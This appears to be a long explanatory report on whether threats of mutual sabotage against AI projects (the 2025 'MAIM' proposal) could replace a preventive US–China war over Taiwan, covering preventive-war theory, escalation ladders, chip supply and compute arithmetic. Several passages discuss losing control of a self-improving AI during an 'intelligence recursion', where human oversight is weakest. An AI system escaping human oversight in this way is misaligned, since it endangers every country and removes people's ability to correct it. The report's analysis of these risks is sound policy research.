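# Whether mutual AI sabotage threats could substitute for preventive war over Taiwan

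## Preventive war, AI sabotage and Taiwan's chips

A preventive war is one that a state starts to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Some strategists fear that competition over artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to one between the United States and China, because the country that fell behind might attack before the other's lead became permanent. Taiwan is an obvious place for such a war to begin, because China claims the island, the United States arms it, and Taiwanese factories make most of the advanced chips on which AI runs. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), an AI safety researcher and two technology executives, proposed that the rivals hold each other back by threatening to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects. Analysts disagree on whether such threats could replace a preventive war over Taiwan, largely because they disagree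 on why states start preventive wars.

### Preventive war and pre-emption

In *Preventive War*, the political scientist Jack Levy defines the term narrowly, as a military response to an adverse shift in relative military power. Levy summarizes the reasoning as "better now than later". A state that expects to decline would rather fight while it can still damage its rival than wait, lose bargaining leverage, face growing demands and perhaps have to fight on worse terms. The specific dispute between the two countries matters less than their relative power.

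A state pre-empts, rather than wages preventive war, when it believes that an attack is imminent and wants the advantage of striking first. Its leaders do not want war but think they have no choice. China would be pre-empting if it bombed American airfields because it expected American bombers within hours, but waging preventive war if it attacked because it expected American AI to outclass its forces in three years. Writers on AI often confuse the two. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an online essay, uses "pre-emptive" for what Levy would call preventive.

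According to Levy, the motive for preventive war is stronger when the expected shift in power is large rather than small, and when it is permanent rather than temporary. A fast shift also strengthens the motive because it leaves the declining state less time to arm, find allies or reach an agreement. The motive is stronger, too, when the shift involves a threshold, such as a first nuclear weapon, beyond which the rival's position changes in one step. It is weaker when the declining state has another way to protect its future security, and Levy includes covert action among the ways to forestall decline.

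Preventive force can also stop short of war. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007, and Levy classes both as limited preventive strikes. Before such a strike, a government must judge how the target will respond, how much of the dangerous capability the strike would remove, and how long the target would need to rebuild. If rebuilding takes only a few years, the gain may not be worth the risk. A target that fights back can also turn a limited strike into an all-out war. In these terms, a quiet cyberattack on an AI project would count as covert action, and a missile attack on a data centre as a limited strike.

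Many declining states have not waged preventive war. Britain let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union or China to stop them from building nuclear weapons.

### The commitment problem

Fear of decline alone does not explain war. War harms both sides, so two states should be able to find a bargain they both prefer to fighting, and a rising state has good reason to offer one while it is still weak. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, traced the failure of such bargains to a commitment problem. The rising state can promise not to exploit its future strength, but no court or world government can enforce the promise, and the state will gain by breaking it once it is strong. The declining state foresees this and may prefer to fight now.

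Fearon put the argument into a small model. Two states divide something of value in every period, and each period counts for less than the one before it by a factor δ between 0 and 1. State A, the rising one, would win a war today with probability p₁, and from the next period on with the higher probability p₂. A war costs state B an amount c. B does better by attacking at once whenever

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

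Roughly, B fights when the power it expects to lose is large compared with the cost of war. Suppose the stake is worth 1 a year and δ is 0.9, which makes its total value 10. B has a 60 per cent chance of winning now and would have 10 per cent next year. If war costs B 1, attacking now is worth 6 − 1 = 5. Waiting is worth at most 1, because even if A concedes everything this year, it will demand everything from next year on, when B would gain nothing by fighting. War remains B's better choice until its cost reaches 5, half the stake's total value. A nuclear exchange would cost far more than that, which is one reason to doubt that the result applies to nuclear powers.

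The declining state in this model fears the peace it would later have to accept, even though it does not expect the rival to attack. It can have this fear while judging the rival's character correctly. Fearon's example is Germany in 1914. A stronger Russia would have pushed harder in the Balkans whatever its overall intentions, and no Russian promise to hold back could be enforced, which made Berlin readier to risk war. In the model, a rising state may gain by giving up or limiting the source of its new strength, because this removes the reason for attacking it. Sabotage aims to limit that source by force.

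The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro later argued that large, rapid power shifts nearly always come from a decision to build something, and that the investment takes time to pay off, as Kocher explains in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*. If rivals can watch the building, they can threaten to strike before it is finished, and a builder who knows this does not start. On this argument, war requires uncertainty about what is being built, as with Iraq's supposed nuclear weapons programme in 2003. The argument is hard to apply to AI. Outsiders can estimate a data centre's capacity from satellite pictures, as *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out, but they have much more trouble telling what algorithms run inside it.

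### What superintelligence could do to the balance of power

Superintelligence means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The fear is that the first state to possess it could invent new weapons, mount devastating cyberattacks or find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces. That state would then hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that rivals can no longer resist militarily. In Fearon's model, p₂ would rise close to 1 and stay there. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) adds that a state's intentions may change as it nears dominance, so even a sincere promise made beforehand does little to reassure its rivals.

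Such an advantage may be impossible. The leading state would have to reduce the expected harm from a retaliatory attack below disastrous levels, and Patell and Guest consider the technical requirements very demanding. They also note that a frightened government might act even if it only perceives such an advantage.

In late 2026 the United States was slightly ahead of China in AI. American companies had the strongest models, while Chinese developers led in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. This compares open models with closed ones, so it is only a rough guide to the gap between the countries. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), a newsletter article, compared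 Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot announced in July, with its American competitors. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's own published results. Neither measure covers models that laboratories have not released.

A US lead of a few months gives China little reason to contemplate war. The argument for preventive war depends on the lead widening suddenly, as it might if AI systems took over designing their successors. It is also unclear whether both governments are pursuing the same goal. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first.

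### Taiwan's disputed status

Taiwan has its own government, but China regards the island as part of its territory. The United States recognises Beijing as the only legal government of China and has no diplomatic relations with Taipei, though the American Institute in Taiwan does the work of an embassy. Under the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, Washington supplies Taiwan with arms for self-defence, including $11.1 billion worth at the end of 2025, according to *Трамп* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

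The United States says it "does not support" Taiwanese independence, but Beijing wants it to say that it opposes independence. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping held a summit in September 2026, Taiwan's deputy foreign minister said American policy had not changed, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. Taiwan policy unchanged after Trump-Xi summit* (2026). Xi pressed the point again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Trump repeated the usual wording, according to the Chinese state news agency's account in Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026). American presidents have generally avoided a firm public promise to fight for the island. It is unclear how long that ambiguity will last, and Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (2026) described American policy as in flux after an earlier summit in May.

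The dispute over Taiwan is decades older than the competition over AI. It also matters to AI because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Anyone who captured or stopped that production would change how much compute, or computing power, AI developers everywhere could get.

### Four meanings of war over Taiwan

"War over Taiwan" can mean an invasion, a blockade, or the destruction or seizure of the island's chip factories. The preventive motive differs in each case.

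China's main reason for invading Taiwan would be its territorial claim, which has nothing to do with AI, but it could also have a preventive motive. If Chinese leaders believed that American AI was about to leave them permanently weaker, they might want to cut the United States off from the chips behind its lead. They might also want to take Taiwan by force while they still could.

China could also blockade Taiwan with ships and aircraft, with the same preventive motive of slowing American AI. A blockade would hold up finished chips, along with the fuel and materials that the fabs need. Because Beijing could tighten or lift it, a blockade resembles graded sabotage more than an invasion does. But the United States might send warships to escort cargo through, and the two navies could still end up fighting.

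Either China or the United States could have a preventive reason to destroy Taiwan's chip fabs. China would have one if it depended on the fabs less than the United States did and saw no other way to slow American AI. The United States would have one if China were about to capture the fabs in working order and use them itself. Until then, the United States has good reason to protect the fabs because they supply American companies.

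Seizing the fabs in working order would, on paper, offer China the most, because it would add to Chinese compute while cutting American supply. If China believed it was falling behind, that would be a preventive motive in the full sense. Fearon describes a separate commitment problem that arises when the thing in dispute is itself a source of power. Handing over part of it strengthens the other side in later demands, so even a small concession looks dangerous. Finland refused to cede a few tiny islands to Stalin in 1939 partly for this reason, and the Winter War followed. Working fabs would pose the same problem, and the prospect of losing them to China would give the United States a preventive reason to fight for Taiwan. However, China might not be able to keep captured fabs running without foreign machines and engineers.

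An American attack prompted by a Chinese lead in AI fits none of these cases well. Taiwan's fabs supply American chip designers, so if the US government feared falling behind, it would consider attacking data centres on the Chinese mainland instead. Any pressure for preventive war over Taiwan would come mostly from China, and any American pressure would depend on China moving first.

### Three possible answers

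The first possibility is that sabotage threats replace the war. If China could cripple an American AI project with a cyberattack, or prevent it by threatening one, it would not need to attack Taiwan over chips. This substitution claim gets some support from Levy's point that alternatives weaken the preventive motive, and from the political scientist Peter Schram's model of "hassling", in which limited force can weaken a rising rival without war. But sabotage could reduce only the part of China's motive that comes from AI, not any territorial motive for invading. The damage would also have to last, because China's fear would return if the project recovered within a few months.

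Sabotage might instead add a new cause of war while leaving the existing ones over Taiwan in place. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, object that a regime of sabotage threatens military escalation. They expect better monitoring to make covert sabotage harder. If AI projects also became resistant to cyberattack, only the threat of missiles would remain, which they consider dangerously unstable. China might also respond to an American attack on its data centres by blockading Taiwan, because that is where it can hurt American AI most easily.

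Sabotage threats might make little difference if AI creates little pressure for preventive war. Rendall and colleagues give three reasons to think the pressure is small: policymakers with no concrete evidence of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, an attack might not eliminate the rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed opponent over an activity that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and that leaders might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. They also expect an AI race to make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to escalate to war.

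Estimates of the likelihood of preventive conflict vary widely. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end, and Zachary Burdette and colleagues, whose work was published by the research organisation RAND, at the low end. If the low estimates are right, there is little risk of preventive war for sabotage threats to reduce, and so little benefit to weigh against whatever risk of escalation they carry.

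## The 2025 proposal for mutual sabotage threats

Hendrycks and colleagues published *Superintelligence Strategy* on 7 March 2025 and revised it in April. The paper covers deterrence between great powers, ways to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and rogue states, and economic and military competitiveness. In the part on deterrence, they expect a standoff in which any state that makes a bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither nuclear power could attack the other without being destroyed itself.

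MAIM is partly a forecast and partly a recommendation, a distinction Delaney draws in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. The forecast is that threats and acts of sabotage will stop any one country from building superintelligence alone. The recommendation is that governments should accept this standoff as the safest available course and make it more stable. Hendrycks and his co-authors say the forecast already describes the AI powers' position, and they add that they are not advocating attacks. Hendrycks was more cautious in a podcast interview from the same month, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025). He said he was describing where the world might be later and was not claiming that China was thinking this way yet.

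### Why superintelligence threatens rivals either way

The argument for MAIM begins with the claim that a state that builds superintelligence will endanger every country if it loses control of the AI, and can use the AI against its rivals if it keeps control. *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, from the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, concludes that rivals would have reason to stop the project in both cases.

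This makes reassurance difficult. If American officials persuaded Beijing that American engineers could keep a superintelligence under control, China would worry less about an accident but more about American power.

In the interview, Hendrycks gave two examples of military technology that a controlled superintelligence might produce: a missile defence good enough to stop a retaliatory strike and sensors that locate hidden nuclear submarines. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics published that September, he and his colleague Adam Khoja put less weight on any single weapon. They think the greater advantage would come from developing and fielding successive breakthroughs faster than anyone else could. Khoja has said that the reply may make a better case for AI deterrence than the original paper.

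Hendrycks and his co-authors mainly want to deter an "intelligence recursion", their term for fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. The term excludes research that people direct with AI's help. In a hypothetical example from Hendrycks, OpenAI has about 200 researchers, and an AI as good as the best of them could run as 100,000 copies, each working around the clock at 100 times human speed. A lead of a few months might then become too large for a rival to close. Loss of control also seems most likely during a recursion, because human oversight would be at its weakest.

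Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. If the process took only days, sabotage would probably come too late. They accept that governments might in that case need to draw the line earlier.

### Why AI projects are hard to protect

A threat of sabotage deters only if the sabotage would probably work. Hendrycks and Khoja think it would, because the most advanced AI development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in very large buildings. The buildings give off so much heat that a developer cannot easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile.

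A government could try to harden a project by burying its data centres and moving its researchers to a guarded site. That would take years and use up money that could have bought chips. Rivals would also see the construction and might act before it was finished. Hendrycks also doubts that American companies could keep out a determned foreign intelligence service. Many of their leading researchers are Chinese citizens with relatives in China, whom Beijing could pressure, and requiring every employee to hold a security clearance would drive away much of the workforce.

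Hendrycks also thinks perfect secrecy would be undesirable, because rivals would be more nervous about a project they could not see into. He and his colleagues therefore recommend security that is good enough to stop terrorists and put much less weight on stopping superpowers. This is unusual advice for a national security strategy, but it follows from the rest of the proposal, since rivals cannot deter a project they are unable to sabotage.

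The argument would weaken if developers learned to spread AI training across many small sites instead of relying on a few enormous ones.

### The escalation ladder

The paper arranges hostile acts against an AI project on an escalation ladder, from mild to severe:

1. Espionage, to learn what the rival is building and where it is vulnerable.
2. Covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers quietly spoil the work. The possible targets include the AI models themselves and the fabs that make the chips.
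3. Overt cyberattack, which disrupts data centres or their power supply in a way that the victim will notice.
4. Kinetic attack, meaning a physical strike on data centres.
5. Broader hostilities, in which a state threatens things that have nothing to do with AI or climbs the escalation ladders that already exist between the great powers.

Hendrycks called kinetic strikes "pretty needless" in the interview because he expects cyberattacks to be enough. Delaney's list goes further than the paper's, past conventional missiles to nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure, although he considers each step much less likely than the one before it.

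A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state threatens to disable a rival's project before the project can produce a weapon. Hendrycks and Khoja conclude that MAIM does not depend on retaliation. It also matters little whether the victim can identify the saboteur, because the prospect of losing the project is itself the deterrent. They call such sabotage "preemption" and compare it with American action against Iran's nuclear programme, though in Levy's terms it is preventive force rather than pre-emption.

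The ladder is also a means of communication. If a state started a recursion and ignored every warning, its rivals would begin with mild interference to show that they objected and were willing to go further. The developer would then have to spend money on defences, which would slow its research even if no serious attack followed. If it kept hardening its sites and refusing to negotiate, the rivals would have evidence of hostile intentions and could consider what Hendrycks and Khoja call "sober next steps", which they do not specify. The paper's ladder places missile strikes and broader hostilities above overt cyberattack, so war remains possible if nobody backs down.

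### Measures to keep the standoff stable

Hendrycks and his co-authors think MAIM could be stable if governments work to keep it stable. They want states to make the escalation ladder clear to one another. If each government knows which acts its rivals consider mild and which severe, it is less likely to mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They also want states to improve their ability to disable AI projects by cyberattack, so that they have less need for missiles.

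The paper also recommends building large data centres far from towns. A strike on a remote site would kill fewer people, and an attack on its power supply would not black out a city. The idea is similar to that of Cold War planners, who came to favour aiming nuclear weapons at military bases rather than cities.

The remaining measures concern transparency. A state that cannot tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service might attack both, so the paper proposes that rivals let each other observe and inspect their data centres. AI systems might eventually carry out some of the inspections, examining the code on site and reporting only whether the developer was complying, so as not to reveal trade or military secrets. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage would give each side the leverage to demand inspections, which they do not expect governments to accept out of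 goodwill. They also think inspection could later replace spying and sabotage as the basis of the standoff.

Inspection is the hardest of these measures to arrange. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, examines the problem through the history of arms control. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. The talks failed, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that required inspectors. Daley draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that access which proves compliance can also expose weaknesses that an enemy could exploit in a war. He adds that a state which expects a large AI lead to bring lasting dominance has little reason to give its rivals any warning. MAIM's defenders could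 answer that the threat of sabotage would make such a state accept inspections, but then the threat would have to work before the measures meant to make it safe were in place.

Hendrycks describes the United States as "basically an open book" to Chinese intelligence, and he wants Washington to get better at spying on AI projects abroad. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda that treats mutual sabotage as one of several possible futures, argues that stability requires each side to have enough visibility and enough capacity for sabotage. If Hendrycks is right, China is closer than the United States to having enough visibility.

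### The substitution claim in premises

*Superintelligence Strategy* is mainly about stopping bids for dominance. The claim that MAIM would also make preventive war less likely is clearest in the reply by Hendrycks and Khoja. They do not number its steps, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate its rivals, and a state that lost control of one would endanger them as well.
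2. The leading state cannot remove this fear with promises. Russia, for example, would take no comfort from American assurances of peaceful use.
3. The pressure to stop the leading state by force therefore comes from superintelligence itself, and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM.
4. A lagging state that sees no way to disrupt or steal its rival's AI may choose preventive war.
5. Rivals can disrupt AI projects by means short of war.
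6. A lagging state that has such means will use them, or threaten to, before it considers war. A leading state that expects this will avoid the most dangerous projects.

If all six premises hold, sabotage threats lower the pressure for preventive war. The second premise is Fearon's commitment problem applied to AI. The third is Hendrycks and Khoja's main reply to critics who blame MAIM for the danger of escalation. They say that an AI race would bring this danger anyway, and that MAIM can "channel these incentives for conflict" into deterrence. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, also treats the fear of a disarming preventive strike as central to the proposal, though she cites it as an example of hype about military AI.

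The fourth premise comes from Hendrycks and Khoja's remark that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, "might prefer outright preventive war" if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' development or stealing their best models. This shows how losing the limited option could lead to war, but not that having the option prevents one.

The proposal therefore depends mostly on its sixth premise, which Hendrycks and Khoja support with less argument than the others. The lagging state must believe that sabotage will work and that the delay will last. The leading state must also accept the damage without hitting back hard. Delaney estimates probabilities for a similar chain of reasoning, with China as the saboteur and the United States as the target. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will come to expect near-total disempowerment from an American superintelligence. If it does, he gives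 a 60 per cent chance that China will carry out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war, which leaves a 40 per cent chance that it will refuse. The chance that all three steps occur is about 25 per cent. These figures are one analyst's judgement, but they show how quickly confidence falls when several uncertain steps must all succeed.

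Hendrycks and Khoja conclude that MAIM's mechanisms would "reduce the chance of preventive war", which is weaker than saying MAIM would remove the pressure for it. They also describe MAIM as a way to gain some years until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

The example of Russia fits Taiwan poorly. Russia has little prospect of building superintelligence first, and Delaney agrees that this may give it a stronger motive for sabotage than China has. But it is China that claims Taiwan, and China also has a strong AI industry. Losing hope of keeping up is supposed to lead to war, but Chinese leaders still have that hope as long as they believe they can catch up, or can copy American models soon after they appear.

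### What the proposal says about Taiwan

*Superintelligence Strategy* treats Taiwan as a weakness in the supply of chips. The chapter on competitiveness recommends making advanced AI chips in the United States, so that a crisis over the island would do less damage. The chapter on deterrence does not discuss a possible war there. Shorter versions of the argument also keep Taiwan separate from deterrence. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter mentions an invasion of Taiwan only under competitiveness. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an opinion article written to present the paper, calls American reliance on Taiwan "a glaring vulnerability" and recommends more domestic chip production.

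In the podcast with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks was asked about the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. He considered the United States and China roughly level in most respects, with chips as the main American advantage, and said the United States would lose that advantage if China invaded or blockaded Taiwan. He said many forecasters put the chance of an invasion this decade at 20 per cent or more, and called it a "clear loss condition that we're sleepwalking into". As a remedy, he suggested making more chips elsewhere. He did not suggest that sabotage threats would make an invasion less likely.

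The reply by Hendrycks and Khoja does not mention Taiwan, and no defender of MAIM argues in these texts that it would prevent a war over the island. That conclusion is an inference from the general claim that sabotage threats reduce the pressure for preventive war. If they do, they should also reduce whatever part of that pressure would fall on Taiwan. The inference also assumes that China would regard sabotage of American AI projects as a replacement for attacking the source of their chips.

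The proposal gives some reason to doubt this premise, because its limited options include attacks on chip supply. Fabs are among the targets of covert sabotage on the second rung of the ladder. Hendrycks and Khoja also cite the fragility of the chip supply chain as evidence that sabotage is feasible, and say that powerful states could block it "for months or years", without saying where or how. The chips in American data centres come largely from Taiwan, so Taiwan would be an obvious target if China wanted to use this option against the United States. An interruption that long could mean a blockade or the destruction of fabs, and both are among the kinds of war over Taiwan that MAIM would have to replace. The top rung could also lead to such a war, since a state that threatens things unrelated to AI might threaten the island itself.

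The severity of an attack on chip supply depends on its form. An insider quietly spoiling production at one fab would be covert sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists destroying chip supply chains among the more extreme steps, alongside destroying data centres. If American officials discovered even minor Chinese sabotage at a Taiwanese fab, they could find it hard to tell whether China was trying to slow an AI project or preparing an invasion.

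The stabilising measures do little to help with this, because Hendrycks and his co-authors designed them mainly for data centres. A company can build its next data centre at a remote site, but it cannot move an existing fab away from the people who live around it. Inspecting American data centres might assure China that no recursion was under way, and so remove a reason to interfere with chip supply. But if inspectors did find a recursion, the fabs would still be a target.

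Making more chips in the United States would weaken China's AI-related motive for attacking Taiwan, because China would gain less by cutting off the island. But a Chinese attempt to sabotage chip production would then have to take place on American soil, which would make US retaliation more likely. The paper recommends domestic production as a way to secure supply and does not consider how it would affect the escalation ladder.

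Delaney does connect sabotage with a war over Taiwan, but as a possible result of the war rather than a substitute for it. He thinks Chinese leaders might find it hard to order attacks on AI sites in the United States in peacetime, but that such attacks would seem "less outlandish" if fighting over the island had already begun.

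## What a war over Taiwan would do to each side's AI

Sabotage threats can prevent a war over Taiwan only if fear of American AI could help to cause one, and several analysts doubt that it could. Even if they are wrong, China would have to believe that attacking the island would slow American AI enough to justify a war. How much it would slow depends on how many of America's chips come from Taiwan and how soon American developers would run short without them.

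### Doubts about the preventive motive

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) might tempt states into war. They define AGI as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, a lower bar than superintelligence. They considered three scenarios and judged the probability of war low in absolute terms. They also thought a state was more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own AGI monopoly than to stop a rival from gaining one. A revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions.

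The United States would probably be the state with an AI monopoly to preserve, and it would target AI projects in China. A Chinese attack on Taiwan to slow American AI would be an attempt to prevent a monopoly, which Burdette and Demelash consider the less likely reason for war. Their work therefore gives little support to the idea that preventive attacks would target Taiwan.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, lists four variables behind their reasoning in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025): the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well force would work, what losses it would bring, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The danger of preventive war is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and expect the first country to keep its lead. Even then, they would have to believe they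 could use force without setting off a general war that might be just as ruinous.

Nuclear weapons make it hard to believe that China would use force against American AI, but they do not protect every target equally. A Chinese missile attack on data centres in Virginia would hit American soil, whereas an attack on Taiwan would leave Washington to decide whether to join the war. Chinese leaders who wanted to use force against American AI might therefore consider Taiwan the safer target, but they could badly misjudge the American response. A cyberattack would be less dangerous than a military attack on either place.

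Burdette and Demelash suggest building dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres to make preventive attacks less attractive. Hendrycks and his co-authors instead want data centres to stay vulnerable enough for a superpower to disable them. If the United States protected its data centres but kept buying its chips from Taiwan, the island's fabs would become the easier way to hurt American AI. To avoid this, the United States would have to protect its chip supply as well.

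China's motive would also be weaker if AGI brought a smaller military advantage than many people expect. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that it would. War is so competitive that armies adapt quickly to one another, which leaves even a perfect intelligence few chances of an easy victory. AGI would also face many of the difficulties that already make decisive victories between great powers rare. This would not reassure leaders who still believed AGI would bring a decisive advantage.

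### What Chinese leaders appear to expect

Outsiders know little about what Chinese leaders expect from AI. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, call it debatable whether Xi and his colleagues think AGI is close. They observe that China seems more interested in applying AI, for example in robotics, than in reaching AGI. Some Chinese researchers are also trying "brain-inspired" designs as an alternative to the large language models that American companies rely on. Delaney reports that influential people in China are less convinced than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence.

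Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, add that neither country yet shows the level of secrecy and technology control seen in the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organisations in the United States constructed almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence.

These observations are better evidence of Chinese ambitions than of Chinese fears. A government can decline to race for superintelligence and still be afraid of an American one. Scepticism about language models reduces that fear, because an official who expects the American approach to fail has no reason to attack it. But it could also leave China unprepared if the approach succeeded. Beijing would then have less time to catch up or negotiate, which in Levy's terms would strengthen the preventive motive.

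China's hope of copying American models could also limit its fear of American AI, but Delaney points out that China might lack the compute to compete even with identical models. A thief who copies a model's parameters in hours still doesn't have a hundred thousand chips. If Chinese leaders did come to fear American AI, the gap in chip supply would therefore be the hardest for them to close by espionage.

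Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think that faster American progress, continued export controls and heated talk in Washington could bring Chinese leaders to that point. Beijing might then look for ways to slow the United States down. They see Taiwan as an obvious target because an attack could both take the island and make the AI competition more even. They repeatedly say that politics would remain the main consideration.

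Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a Taiwan crisis more dangerous, perhaps partly because of the risk of miscalculation. They argue that governments cannot count AI capabilities as they count aircraft and missiles, so both sides might go to war expecting to win. One side might also enter a confrontation unaware that hackers had already compromised its systems. A war that began this way would not be preventive, and the option of sabotaging data centres would do nothing to stop it. Covert sabotage might even make miscalculation more likely.

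### Where the chips come from

Taiwan made virtually all of the advanced chips for leading AI models as of August 2025, according to Powers-Riggs and Bresnick. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of these chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures them. A few companies can make very advanced chips, but only TSMC did so at the scale and precision the largest AI models require.

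TSMC also has a factory in Arizona, which opened in late 2024 and began making 4-nanometre chips, including some for Nvidia, in early 2025. The company has committed more than $100 billion to further American fabs, a research centre and packaging plants, which join a processor and its memory into a finished component. Until the packaging plants are running, chips made in Arizona have to go to Taiwan for packaging before customers can use them, so a blockade of Taiwan could cut off the supply of these chips too. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought it unlikely that the United States would gain meaningful independence from Taiwan before 2030, although TSMC was reportedly speeding up construction.

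China makes its own AI chips, but in 2025 they were slower and less efficient than Nvidia's. Chinese companies also struggled to produce them in large numbers because the United States restricts sales of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. In 2024 the head of Huawei's cloud business said nobody would deny that China's computing power was limited. The Chinese developer DeepSeek delayed a model for lack of compute. Still, the four-month average lag that Epoch AI found in 2026 suggests that Chinese developers have done well with the chips they have.

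Hendrycks and his co-authors claim that an invasion of Taiwan would hurt Western AI more than Chinese AI. This is probably right for the supply of new chips, since export controls have already cut China off from most of what TSMC makes for Nvidia. But a war would also threaten the chips China still gets. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, and that smugglers bring in others. A war would also invite sanctions on the foreign materials and equipment that Chinese fabs still need.

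Taiwan's importance to the chip industry once seemed to protect it, because China would have damaged its own economy by attacking. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that this "silicon shield" has weakened as export controls have reduced what China gets from Taiwan's best fabs. China therefore has less to lose if those fabs stop production.

Defense Priorities, an American think tank that favours a restrained foreign policy, says fears that China could capture and use the fabs are overblown, because the United States and its allies would cut off vital inputs. Still, in June 2022 Chen Wenling, a prominent Chinese economist and former official, called for China to seize TSMC (McKinney 2024, *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*). The proposal is evidence that the chip industry can feature in Chinese arguments for taking the island, although one economist's view does not amount to government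 policy.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick infer from the new chip factories in Arizona that China has a shrinking window in which attacking Taiwan would seriously slow American AI. This is Levy's "better now than later" logic. The domestic chip production that Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend might therefore give Beijing a reason to attack sooner, even though it would make Taiwan a less useful target in the 2030s.

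### Losing fabs compared with losing data centres

An example with invented numbers shows how the two kinds of attack differ. Suppose the leading country has 100 units of compute and adds 10 units a month, 8 of them from Taiwan. After a year it would normally have 220 units, but if a war cut off the supply from Taiwan at the start, it would have 124, which is 44 per cent less. The 100 units already in its data centres would keep running throughout.

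Suppose instead that a cyberattack disables 60 units for three months, engineers then restore all of them, and new chips keep arriving as usual. The table compares the leader's available compute in each case.

| Months after the attack | No attack | Taiwan cut off | 60 units disabled for three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 102 (7% less) | 50 (55% less) |
| 6 | 160 | 112 (30% less) | 160 (no loss) |
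| 12 | 220 | 124 (44% less) | 220 (no loss) |
| 24 | 340 | 148 (56% less) | 340 (no loss) |

The cyberattack does most of its harm in the first weeks and then wears off, while the harm from losing Taiwan is barely noticeable after a month but keeps growing. The cyberattack destroys 180 unit-months of computing work (60 units for three months). Losing Taiwan deprives the leader of only about 36 unit-months in the same period, but the total passes 180 before the end of the seventh month.

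Attacking Taiwan and sabotaging American AI with a cyberattack are imperfect substitutes. If the Chinese government feared an intelligence recursion within weeks, it would gain very little from attacking Taiwan, because the recursion could run on chips that American companies already owned. A cyberattack would do little to stop a steady American build-up over five years, since engineers could repair the damage within months.

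This is a problem for the view that pressure for preventive war would lead China to attack Taiwan. The pressure should be strongest when the shift in power is sudden, but then the loss of the fabs would come too late to matter. An attack makes more sense in a slower competition, where each advance needs many more chips than the last. But a slower competition also gives China more time to build its own fabs, copy American models or reach an agreement. China would therefore have both a reason to attack and an effective way to do it only if American AI advanced slowly enough for a chip shortage to hold it back, yet quickly enough for China to lose hope of catching up.

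Cutting off Taiwan would not put China ahead quickly either. Suppose China has 40 units of compute and adds 4 a month, only 1 of which depends on Taiwan. After a year without a war, the United States would have 220 units to China's 88, or 2.5 times as much. With Taiwan cut off from both, it would have 124 to China's 76, or 1.6 times as much. At these rates, China would need five years to catch up. It could take longer because the United States would spend those years building fabs elsewhere, but it could also take less time because American chips would be ageing and China might expand its own production faster.

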